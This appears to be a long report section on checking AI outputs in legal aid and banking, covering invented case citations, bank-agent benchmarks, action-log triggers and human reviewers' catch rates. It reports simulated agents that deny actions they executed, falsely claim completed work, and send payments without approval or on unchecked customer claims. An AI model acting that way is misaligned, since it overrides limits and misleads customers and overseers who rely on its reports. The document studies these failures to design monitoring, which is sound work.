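An assistant can cite a case that does not exist, and a program can detect this by looking the case up. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or paired one case's name with another's reference. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a GPT-5.1 document with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing an invented one. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make the true figure lower.

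Language models seem to make more errors when they cite cases than when they cite statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and precedents that language models mentioned in exam essays. The models had invented or misstated 67% of the precedents and 15% of the laws. An assistant for the public could avoid many of these errors by citing statutes and official court guides instead of cases. Its users are also more likely to be able to read those sources.

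A failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented, because free databases of American cases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener, a large free database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere, flagged 25%. When a lookup fails, someone with a commercial database should therefore check the citation, and the assistant should hold back the sentence that relies on it until then.

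The harder error to detect is a citation to a real case that does not support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs and, in some of them, substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

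In one example, the correct page contained a rule about judging statements in context, and the substituted page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly stated the rule. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with such a false assurance. A reviewer who read the model's explanation but not the page would be worse off than one with no explanation.

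Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told models to check the page itself. The table applies the results for court opinions to an invented set of 1,000 citations, 50 of which point to a page that doesn't support the claim.

| Checker | Errors caught, of 50 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 30 | 124 |
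| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 37 | 185 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models flag more citations overall, without making them better at picking out the bad ones. GPT-5.4's results fit that conclusion, because it caught seven more errors but raised 61 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 caught eight more errors with nine more false alarms, which does not fit, so a firm should test the prompt on the model it uses. It should also consider that a wrong page number is a mild error for a member of the public, and that some of the altered citations still supported the claim by chance.

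Some citation checks don't need a language model. For GPT-5, 92% of the missed citations that included a quotation quoted words that were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have found most of these errors. A firm could first look up the case, compare its name with the reference, then search for any quoted words, and use a model only to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

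Liu and colleagues tested systems that do the whole check themselves, searching databases and reading opinions. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, and added AI-written case summaries. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 20 more than Claude Code and raise about 100 more false alarms. Those extra false alarms may be acceptable for a court filing. A chatbot for the public would need a quicker check, because GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps for a short excerpt.

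Some errors would pass all of these checks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must also fit the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. A real decision that supports the claim word for word does not help a tenant if a higher court has overruled it or it comes from another state. CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes another error, in which a model adds a plausible detail to a real case, such as the length of a criminal sentence, when the decision contains no such detail. A search for contradictions would miss this error because nothing in the decision conflicts with the added detail.

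### Confidence when facts are missing

Published tests of confidence scores on legal questions from the public appear to be even scarcer than those on financial questions. The closest evidence is about whether models decline to answer when they lack the facts. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks use questions a lawyer has already organized, whereas people without lawyers leave out facts that matter and bury others in a long story. They cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer. They also cite research in which models became more confident as they received more text, even though it still did not contain the answer.

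Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law questions and gave them to three small OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' accuracy ranking changed. The models are old and the sample is small, and Lou and Shin claim only that the problem deserves study.

A confidence score may therefore be least reliable for the users who most need a referral. An assistant can check for missing facts instead of relying on the score. For example, a fixed rule could require the user's location, the document type and the delivery date before the assistant answers a question about a deadline. If the user can't supply all three, the question goes to a person, whatever the confidence score.

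### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system limited the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) to explaining how to handle a dead person's estate through the state's courts. AVA draws on the court system's probate documents and does not search the wider web. Because it covers one procedure in one state, the subject and jurisdiction are known before a user asks a question.

A consultant on AVA, the Alaska court system's AI chatbot, told NBC News that the court had expected the project to take three months but had spent more than a year and three months on it, according to Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*. Perlo (2026), in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, links the delays to hallucinations and unexpected results. The court released AVA in January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026).

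The AVA team wrote 91 test questions about probate, according to the NBC report in the AI Incident Database, and one of the project's leaders said the assistant needed to be 100% accurate. A test of that size could not show that it was, because even if AVA had answered all 91 questions correctly, its true error rate could still have been as high as about 3%. Thomson Reuters describes another court chatbot whose team reports 99% accuracy, but that figure does not show whether the errors were wrong room numbers or wrong deadlines. A court would learn more by testing questions about deadlines separately and in larger numbers.

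### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant asks a legal-aid charity's assistant, "How do I answer an eviction notice? I got it nine days ago." The assistant replies that tenants should file a written answer with the court before the deadline and keep a copy. The reply is correct in general, and high confidence in it would be justified.

Four of the signals in the table are present. A deadline is probably running, someone may have served court papers, the tenant has not said where they live, and their home is at risk. There are no confidential facts yet and no citation to check. The tenant has not asked which course of action to take, although they may well ask in the next message whether to fight or move out.

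The deadline to answer depends on the missing location. In New York, a tenant sued for unpaid rent has ten days after service to answer, so this tenant would have one day left. California allows ten court days after personal service, which leaves at least three. Florida allows five days, not counting weekends and holidays, so the deadline would normally have passed.

"Eviction notice" is also ambiguous. If the paper is a landlord's own letter, there may be no court case to answer. In New York, it could be the 14-day rent demand that a landlord must usually send before suing. The tenant would then have five days to pay and nothing to file. The assistant can resolve most of this ambiguity by asking where the home is and whether the paper names a court.

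In choosing between an AI answer and a review, the bank assumed that a reviewer was available, but legal aid often cannot offer one in time. Lou and Shin cite a figure from the early 2010s that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. New York City has since funded lawyers for many tenants, but other places have not. Holding the reply until an adviser is free could make this tenant miss the deadline.

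The trade-off depends on how many tenants the advisers reach before the deadline. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the AI's answer alone would lead 80 of 1,000 tenants to miss it. Advisers catch 80% of these errors when they reach the tenant in time. If the charity holds the answer and the adviser is late, half of the tenants affected miss the deadline because they had no guidance.

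| What the charity does | Missed deadlines if advisers reach 90% in time | If they reach 70% in time |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the AI's answer only | 80 | 80 |
| Holds the answer until an adviser calls | 64 | 161 |
| Sends the answer at once and refers the tenant | 22 | 35 |

Holding the AI's answer for review is only slightly better than no review when advisers are quick, and twice as bad as no review when they are slow. On these assumptions, holding it is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 6% chance of causing a missed deadline when advisers reach 90% of tenants, or more than a 17% chance when they reach 70%. Review before sending therefore suits services where a supervisor is on hand, as with Citizens Advice's Caddy, which helps the charity's own advisers. When a tenant is writing alone at night, the assistant should answer and refer them to an adviser at the same time.

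The immediate answer should contain only advice that is safe wherever the tenant lives. It should tell the tenant to look for a court name and a date on the paper, contact that court the same day, and not wait for the adviser. The assistant should give a specific deadline only once it knows the tenant's location and what the document is. Otherwise, a Florida tenant might read a ten-day deadline that doesn't apply to them and stop worrying.

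Most of these referrals will be unnecessary, since 920 of the 1,000 tenants would have met their deadline anyway. At 20 minutes a call, the advisers would spend about 333 hours to prevent 58 missed deadlines when they reach 90% in time, or just under six hours per missed deadline prevented. That seems well worth it to keep someone from losing a home by default. But the charity may not have 333 hours, and each unnecessary call delays another person who also has no lawyer. The charity can reduce that harm by first helping the callers with the fewest days left, so that the New York tenant with one day speaks to an adviser before a tenant whose notice expires next month.

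## Simulated bank agents and errors the transcript does not show

If an assistant only answers questions, a reviewer can judge it by reading its answers. An agent that can also cancel a loan, refund a fee or send a payment may make mistakes in the bank's systems that the chat does not show. Suppose the customer with the £420 payment gets a better reply this time: "I've blocked your card and opened a dispute." Anyone reading the chat would approve, even if the agent never called the function that blocks cards. A thief could then keep spending, and the customer would have no reason to ring the bank.

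The action log would show the missing block. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's work into reading records, changing records and communicating with the customer. A bank can then check whether the agent's claims match its actions, whether the figures it quotes match the records it read, and whether its actions and statements follow the bank's policy. Cao and colleagues applied these checks, and two on how well the agent served the customer, to simulated airline and shop conversations. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the original benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, so the range is approximate.

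### One bank, four models, five set-ups

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a bank. Huyut pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the results. The simulated bank gave its agent 13 functions for making changes, such as refunding a fee, and six for looking up information. The bank's manual had 40 sections, and its main rules paraphrased EU law on credit, payments, investments, data protection and money laundering. The functions always worked, so the bank's systems never blocked a forbidden action.

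Huyut wrote 39 situations and gave each one two wordings and two levels of pressure, making 156 cases. Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, handled every case in five set-ups, for 3,120 conversations in total. A program scored the actions the agent executed and the messages it sent. A conversation counted as a violation if the agent did something forbidden, an over-refusal if it failed to do something required, and correct if it did neither. The table shows the share of correct conversations.

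| Set-up | All four models | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank runs the lookups, model makes one decision | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Model chooses each step, with the manual in its prompt | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Same, but the model must search for the manual's rules | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Same as the second, plus a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
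| Same as the second, plus a reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

The average error rates differ by less than five points, but Qwen's was 6.4% with a reviewer and 17.9% when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's hardly changed. The evidence that set-ups affect some models more than others is only suggestive, because the test fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Even so, a bank that moves its manual from the prompt to a search tool should measure its error rate again before reusing its old review thresholds.

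In the search set-up, a failed search is also a possible signal that a conversation needs review. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of the conversations where their searches found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the others. Reviewing all 111 conversations with failed searches would have caught 19 of the 72 violations (26%). A random sample of the same size would have caught about 18%, so the signal is weak. A bank could make it more specific by flagging conversations where an agent cancels a loan without retrieving the section on cancelling loans.

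Other plausible signals were even weaker. An impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets raised violations only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which may be due to chance. Agents rarely did things in the wrong order, such as disclosing a balance before checking the customer's identity. They made such errors five times when they had to search for the rules and never in the three other set-ups Huyut compared.

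### Review by a second copy of the model

In the set-up with a reviewer, a second copy of the same model read the manual and the conversation, and could block any message or account change before it took effect. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, or from 60 to 40 conversations out of 624. In the same cases, 24 violations disappeared when the reviewer was added and four new ones appeared. Over-refusals were 1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it, although Huyut had predicted that it would also stop legitimate requests. The main drawback was the extra computation, since the models had to read about 1.8 times as much text.

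The reviewer helped much more with some rules than others. It raised the share of correct conversations about unauthorised payments from 69% to 88%, but left the share for loan withdrawals at 67%. Huyut suggests that the second copy makes the same mistake with dates as the first. This fits the earlier finding that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Huyut also cites research in which a same-model reviewer rejected 35% of correct maths answers, so a bank should measure over-refusals for its own model instead of assuming they will stay low.

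A bank could use the reviewer's objections to choose conversations for a person to check. The reviewer blocked at least one step in 14.1% of conversations, or about 88. If all 24 violations that disappeared were in these conversations, about 27% of the flags would have marked a real problem. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic, where most requests are easier than Huyut's. A person would see any of the 40 remaining violations only if the reviewer had objected to another step in the same conversation.

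### A loan withdrawn one day too late

EU consumers can withdraw from many credit agreements within 14 days. Huyut's bank counts those days from the day after signing, and the date in the simulation is always 26 October 2026. Customers give the date they signed, so the agent has to work out whether the period has ended.

| Loan signed | Days before 26 October | Last day to withdraw | Correct action |
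|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October | 5 | 4 November | Process |
| 13 October | 13 | 27 October | Process |
| 12 October | 14 | 26 October | Process |
| 11 October | 15 | 25 October | Refuse |
| 26 September | 30 | 10 October | Refuse |

For the loan signed on 11 October, day one is 12 October and day 14 is 25 October, so the customer's request on 26 October is one day late. This is easy to get wrong because there are exactly 14 full days between 11 and 26 October. An agent that counts only those days will conclude that the customer is just in time and process the withdrawal.

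Agents handled only 67% to 71% of withdrawal cases correctly, depending on the set-up. The cases included a mortgage, which the manual excludes from this process whatever the date. Huyut does not report the mortgage results separately, so some failures may not come from miscounting days. The other weak area was a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments, where accuracy ranged from 60% to 88%.

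In 154 conversations, agents processed a withdrawal they should have refused, and in 56 they refunded a payment after the 13-month limit. These make up 210 of the 287 violations (73%). An ordinary program can add 14 days to a date without error, so one that checked dates and loan types before each action could have prevented most of the violations.

The program still needs the right rule for counting days. 25 October 2026 is a Sunday, and some legal periods that end on a Sunday are extended to the next working day. Huyut's manual counts days in its own way and is stricter than the law in several other places, so a violation in this experiment breaches the manual but not always the law. A bank's lawyers would have to settle the weekend rule once, and the program could then apply it to every customer.

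### Messages that deny what the agent has done

Every customer in the experiment sent a second message that Huyut had written in advance. When the right answer was no, the customer used this message to push back, for example by asking for an exception because the deadline had only just passed. In the typical failure, the agent had already processed the late withdrawal when it replied that the period had expired and it couldn't process the request.

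The bank has cancelled the loan, but the customer believes it is still running and may spend the money, then find that the bank wants it back. Someone checking only the chat would see a correct refusal.

Two language models compared the agents' messages with the actions the agents had executed. They agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26% of violations, or about 75 conversations. The rate was highest, at 41%, in the set-up where the agent made one decision and wrote its list of actions and its message together. In several of those conversations, the agent listed the withdrawal, then detected its mistake with the dates while writing the message, but the bank's software still executed the list.

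The 26% figure is less certain than the violation rates. Huyut treats this part of the analysis as exploratory, and the scripted second message is worded as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denials. Both judges were also among the four models in the experiment. Huyut labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' labels and found good agreement (0.81 out of 1), but only one person did this check. The 26% comes from the stricter way of combining the judges' labels, and the looser way gives 41%, so the true rate could be well above 26%.

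Agents can also claim to have done something they have not done. Huyut found this in only 0.1% of conversations. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 1,730 failed customer-service tasks from a public benchmark and found that 36% ended with a message that the job was done. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Advani counted any failed task whose last message sounded complete, which could include cases where the agent did the wrong thing and truthfully reported it. Huyut's functions also never failed, whereas a real payment system sometimes rejects a request.

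Advani's results also suggest that language models are poor at finding these errors when they only read the conversation. Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task, but none had an AUROC above 0.65, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 and found four to eight times as many false claims for the same number of reviews. Huyut's judges had an easier task, because they received a list of executed actions and only had to compare it with the messages. A bank that uses a language model for this check should give it the same narrow task.

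### Correct outcomes from incorrect processes

Checking the final record is not enough either. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that file the same dispute about an unauthorised payment. Under Regulation E, a US bank that requires written confirmation of an error reported orally must tell the customer so, and give the address to send it to, when the customer reports the error. Only one agent does this, but the two dispute records are identical.

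The benchmark contains 120 simulated tasks in six regulated services, and seven models attempted each one. The models reached the correct final record in 582 of 840 runs, but they broke at least one process rule in 466 of those 582 (80.1%). The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs ended with the correct record and only 5.7% also followed the process.

These figures look much worse than Huyut's, even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Flash handled between 85% and 93% of Huyut's cases correctly, but it passed both of CXBench's checks in 13% of runs across all six services. Huyut's program mostly checked for forbidden actions and missing required ones. A run fails CXBench if it misses any applicable item on a list of process requirements, so a missing notice counts as much as an action taken without the customer's consent.

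A language model graded compliance with most of the process rules. The published accuracy figures imply that an expert found process failures in 93 of 120 conversations, while the model found them in 87, so harsh grading does not seem to explain the high failure rate. However, the team had used the same conversations to refine the grader, and the experts were software engineers, not compliance lawyers.

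Sending every failure of this kind to a person would mean reviewing about nine in ten of the banking conversations in CXBench. A bank would do better to have its software add the required notice whenever an agent files a dispute. A person would then need to see only the cases where the notice was not sent.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Huyut tested mid-sized models with their reasoning features turned off, because some banks cannot send customer data to an outside provider. Stronger models may count days correctly, but other benchmarks suggest that they still act without permission or on claims they have not checked.

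The banking tasks in Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), *τ-Knowledge*, require an agent to find its instructions among about 700 documents. The best score was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Even with the right documents supplied, the best score was only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* still gave about the same figures for published results, though newer models may do better.

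About 4% of the failures happened because the agent trusted the customer too much. In one task, the agent filed a dispute and the bank's system returned a status of "under review". The customer then claimed that all their disputes had been approved and asked for the money, and many agents paid it without checking. A reviewer would need the status in the log to see that the customer's claim was false.

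In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, at high reasoning settings. The agents assisted bank employees, not customers. In nine tasks, they needed approval for a specific action and amount. The table shows how often agents that went ahead did so without approval or with the wrong amount.

| Model | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|
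| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 67 |

In one of these tasks, the agent had to pay off a truck loan with interest up to the day of payment. GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the right amount in all eight attempts, but in five of them it relied on an approval for a figure $20.47 too high. A bank might well tolerate such a small discrepancy. Gemini made a more serious mistake. It sent $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised, although it had read that its request for the larger sum was still pending.

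Checks on totals can also miss errors. In another task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. In all eight of Gemini's attempts and seven of Grok's, the agent distributed exactly $40,000 but overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two. A bank therefore has to check each payment as well as the total.

All four studies used simulated customers or staff, so none of them shows how often these errors happen at a real bank. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private to stop developers training on them, which also makes the results hard for others to check. Huyut works for a bank in Turkey and declares this as a competing interest. Huyut's finding that a cheap reviewer makes locally run models safer is convenient for banks, but the cases, code and conversation records are published, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

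### Transferring customers too often or too rarely

There is little published data on whether agents pass customers to a person at the right time. Benchmarks usually score the final record, so they do not measure how many transfers were unnecessary or missed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that one of 11 failures on a set of telecoms tasks was a premature transfer, where the agent gave up instead of troubleshooting. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) treats a transfer without cause as a fault, but reports that most failures came from misreading the request or doing the work incorrectly.

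The manual required the agent to block the card and escalate when a customer reported an unauthorised payment after the 13-month limit. Huyut's results include 60 conversations in which the agent did not escalate such a report. This is probably another effect of the date errors, because an agent that treats a late claim as in time would not apply the rule for late claims.

How many transfers are too many depends on the agent's instructions. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, an agent that can deal with a problem itself should keep trying until the customer has asked for a person four times, unless a more specific rule applies. A bank that copied this policy could breach EU customers' right to human help before they sign a contract. When California's law applies, the 15-minute clock would start at the customer's first request, and the agent would use part of that time trying to solve the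 problem itself. A good benchmark score therefore does not show that an agent's transfers would be lawful.

A bank can count both errors from its own logs. A transfer was probably unnecessary if the manual allowed the agent to solve the problem and the agent never tried. A transfer was missing if the manual required one for that kind of case and the log contains none. The second count is accurate only if the agent or another program identified the case correctly, so the bank would still need to check some conversations by hand.

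### Fixed triggers from the action log

The errors in these experiments suggest the following fixed triggers.

| What the program finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| An action is outside its time limit | Block it, and send it to a person if the date is missing or in dispute |
| The agent's message denies a change in the log | Hold the message and send the conversation to a person |
| The agent's message claims a change that is not in the log | Hold the message and send the conversation to a person |
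| A payment has no approval for that recipient and amount | Block it until someone with authority approves it |
| The log lacks a step that the manual requires | Alert a person before the deadline for that step |

The first and fourth triggers have to work before the agent acts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn a written policy into checks that allow or block each function call within microseconds, without using a language model. The checks rely on results from the bank's systems and on what the customer has said, never on the agent's claims. A bank should accept the customer's word only on matters the customer can decide, such as whether to go ahead with a payment. Otherwise, a customer could get past the check by falsely claiming that their disputes had been approved.

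The second and third triggers are harder to build because a program has to interpret the agent's message. The bank can rely less on that step if its software sends the customer a confirmation, written directly from the log, after every change. The customer with the late withdrawal would then get a notice that the bank had cancelled the loan, whatever the agent had said, and could object the same day. This would not help if the agent had done nothing, because there would be no change to confirm.

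For the £420 payment, an earlier trigger alerted a person if the card block was still missing an hour after the customer's report. If the agent says it has blocked the card, the bank can immediately check that claim against the log. The bank could then alert a person to a missing block within seconds, so the thief would not have an hour to use the card.

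## How well human reviewers catch the errors sent to them

Even if a bank alerts a person to a missing card block within seconds, that person still has to notice what is wrong and act on it. In the threshold formula, r is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and the examples so far have assumed that it is 80%. Published measurements range from about 25% to about 85%. They come from medicine, teaching and law, because there appear to be no tests of people who review a bank's chats.

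### Measured catch rates

Checking AI-drafted messages to patients is probably the closest task to checking a bank assistant's replies. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts and had physicians review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and missed false statements about as often as omissions.

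Reviewers did much better in a legal experiment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases in which the person being sued had not responded. They decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owned the debt. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file. The table covers the five requirements that at least one case failed, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

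| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Valid items wrongly rejected, of 931 | about 128 (14%) | about 70 (8%) |

Students with the AI system also worked 26% faster. The 84% refers to defects in court filings, many of which the AI had pointed out, so it is not a direct estimate of how often people notice an AI's own mistakes. Worledge and colleagues report that students with the AI caught most of its mistakes too, but students without it tended to do slightly better on the same items.

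The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes for each case, while the Los Angeles court's own attorneys have no checklist and spend about four minutes. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had granted all six. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that people under a normal workload may catch far fewer errors than people in an experiment.

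### What a lower catch rate does to the threshold

A bank that has not measured r, the share of errors its reviewers catch, should calculate its thresholds for more than one value of r. If a review costs £4, c/r is £5 when reviewers catch 80% of errors and £10 when they catch 40%, so every threshold is twice as high at 40%.

| Loss if the error stands | Threshold if r is 80% | Threshold if r is 40% |
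|---|---|---|
| £10 | 50% | 100% |
| £200 | 2.5% | 5% |
| £420 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| £5,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At the lower catch rate (r = 40%), the example bank's average error rate of 2% no longer justifies a review for the £420 payment. It does if the bank also counts the £150 in late fees and borrowing costs, which lowers the threshold to about 1.8%.

Raising the threshold saves reviewers' time but doesn't help the customers who still receive wrong answers. The example bank's 670 daily flags include 180 errors, of which reviewers stop 144 if their catch rate, r, is 80% and 72 if it is 40%. At the lower rate, they would stop only 80 of the 200 errors even if they read all 10,000 conversations with the same care. The bank would gain far more by improving the reviews than by changing the threshold.

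Reviewers also reject correct answers, as the law students did. If they spoil a share s of the correct answers they see, at a cost of K each, review pays when

p > (c + sK) / (rL + sK)

Suppose r is 80% and s is 8%, as it was for students with AI help. If a spoiled answer costs £20 in confusion and delay, the threshold for a £200 loss rises from 2.5% to about 3.5%. If a spoiled answer costs £200, the threshold rises to 11%.

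### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on a machine's output and discounting information that contradicts it. A reviewer may accept the machine's error, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the £420 case, a reviewer might read the sentence about pending payments, agree that it is true, and approve the reply without asking why nobody had blocked the card.

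Much of the older evidence on automation bias comes from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this evidence in 2010 and attributed the bias to limited attention. In their explanation, people with several demands on their attention check less of what a machine appears to be handling, so even careful staff can show the bias.

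In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made judgements about tutoring after seeing an AI system's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%, so they caught about 34% and 25% of the errors. A control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong labels caused some of the mistakes.

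Having to correct an answer can also discourage people from rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank could avoid this by letting reviewers reject a reply with one click and having a colleague write the new one. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so r may also depend on which reviewers the bank chooses.

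Business consultants showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task chosen to lie just beyond the AI's abilities, those who used AI were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo (2026), who reanalyses the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, cautions that the published data cannot show whether they trusted the AI too much or thought the stakes were too low to justify checking.

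*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and evidence of the bias among similar experts in the other nine was much weaker. Studies of the public therefore probably overstate the problem for a bank's trained staff. But the physicians who checked patient messages were also experts, and they missed most of the errors.

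Companies can't rely on customers to catch the errors that reviewers miss. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to invest a hypothetical pension, then randomly gave each an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Of these employees, 81% revised their choices, and 95% of those who did moved towards the advice they received, typically about halfway.

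### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have mostly studied it in visual searches, such as reading X-rays and screening baggage. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share and raised more false alarms.

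A majority vote doesn't help when each person misses more than half of the targets. If each of three independent reviewers catches a share p, the majority catches p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p at 48.9%, the majority catches 48.4%, and Epping and colleagues found that misses rose with the number of votes. A bank would do better to act when any one reviewer objects. Three independent reviewers would then catch 87%, though with more false alarms. The real figure would be lower, because the rarity of targets biases all three reviewers in the same direction.

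The effect should be strongest in the random checks of unflagged conversations, where the example bank has only 20 errors among 9,330. If reviewers find six errors in 3,000 such checks, the bank will estimate the detector's recall at 89% if r is 80%, but at 79% if r is 40%. Images of cells are very different from chats, so the size of the effect for text is unknown, but the bank should measure r separately for its random checks.

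### Alert fatigue and false alarms in finance

Alert fatigue means that people take less care as false alarms accumulate. Like the prevalence effect, it depends on how rare real problems are, but it also depends on how many false alarms a person has already dealt with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human-factors research which found that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. Few experiments appear to have measured fatigue in people who review AI answers, so this mechanism has weaker support than the other two. A bank could test for it by comparing how many known errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

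Money-laundering teams have long worked with many false alarms. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that more than 95% of alerts in money-laundering detection and trade surveillance are false. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible, though it isn't an official measurement. At the base rate of about 0.1% used in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would be right in fewer than one in 50 alerts.

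Measured precision can be much higher when the target is narrow. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that looks for money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. Under the old rules, 61% of 211 monthly alerts were genuine. With a new system that also writes an explanation of each alert, 89% of 302 were genuine. False alarms fell from about 82 a month to about 33. If the analysts who read the explanations also decided which alerts were genuine, persuasive wording could have contributed to the higher percentage.

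There seem to be no official or peer-reviewed figures on the precision of communications surveillance, in which US broker-dealers review staff emails and chats for misconduct. This task closely resembles reviewing chatbot conversations, but without such figures a bank can't use it to predict how many false alarms its own reviewers will tolerate.

### Why more flags can leave more errors uncaught

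Extra flags take time away from the conversations already in the queue. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory to describe this. If an answer contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Suppose five reviewers have 2,400 minutes a day between them, κ is five minutes, and they divide their time equally among the flags. The table shows what happens as the example bank lowers its threshold. The figures for 1,500 flags are a further invented case.

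| Flags a day | Minutes per flag | Errors in the queue | r | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.0 | 120 | 80% | 96 |
| 670 | 3.6 | 180 | 51% | 92 |
| 1,500 | 1.6 | 195 | 27% | 53 |

The queue of 670 contains 60 more errors than the queue of 300, but the reviewers catch four fewer. With 1,500 flags, the detector's recall is almost perfect, but 147 of the day's 200 errors still go uncaught. Reviewers would catch more errors if they spent longer on the most suspicious conversations, and fewer if they became less careful as false alarms increased.

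Even with unlimited time, a reviewer has reason to check less when errors are rare. In Lijo's example, κ is again five minutes, a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work, and a repair takes ten minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. At any rate above that, the best checking time leaves uncaught errors in about 0.85% of all answers. The catch rate is then 1 − (0.85% ÷ error rate), which is 98% in a queue where 40% of answers are wrong, 83% where 5% are, and 58% where 2% are.

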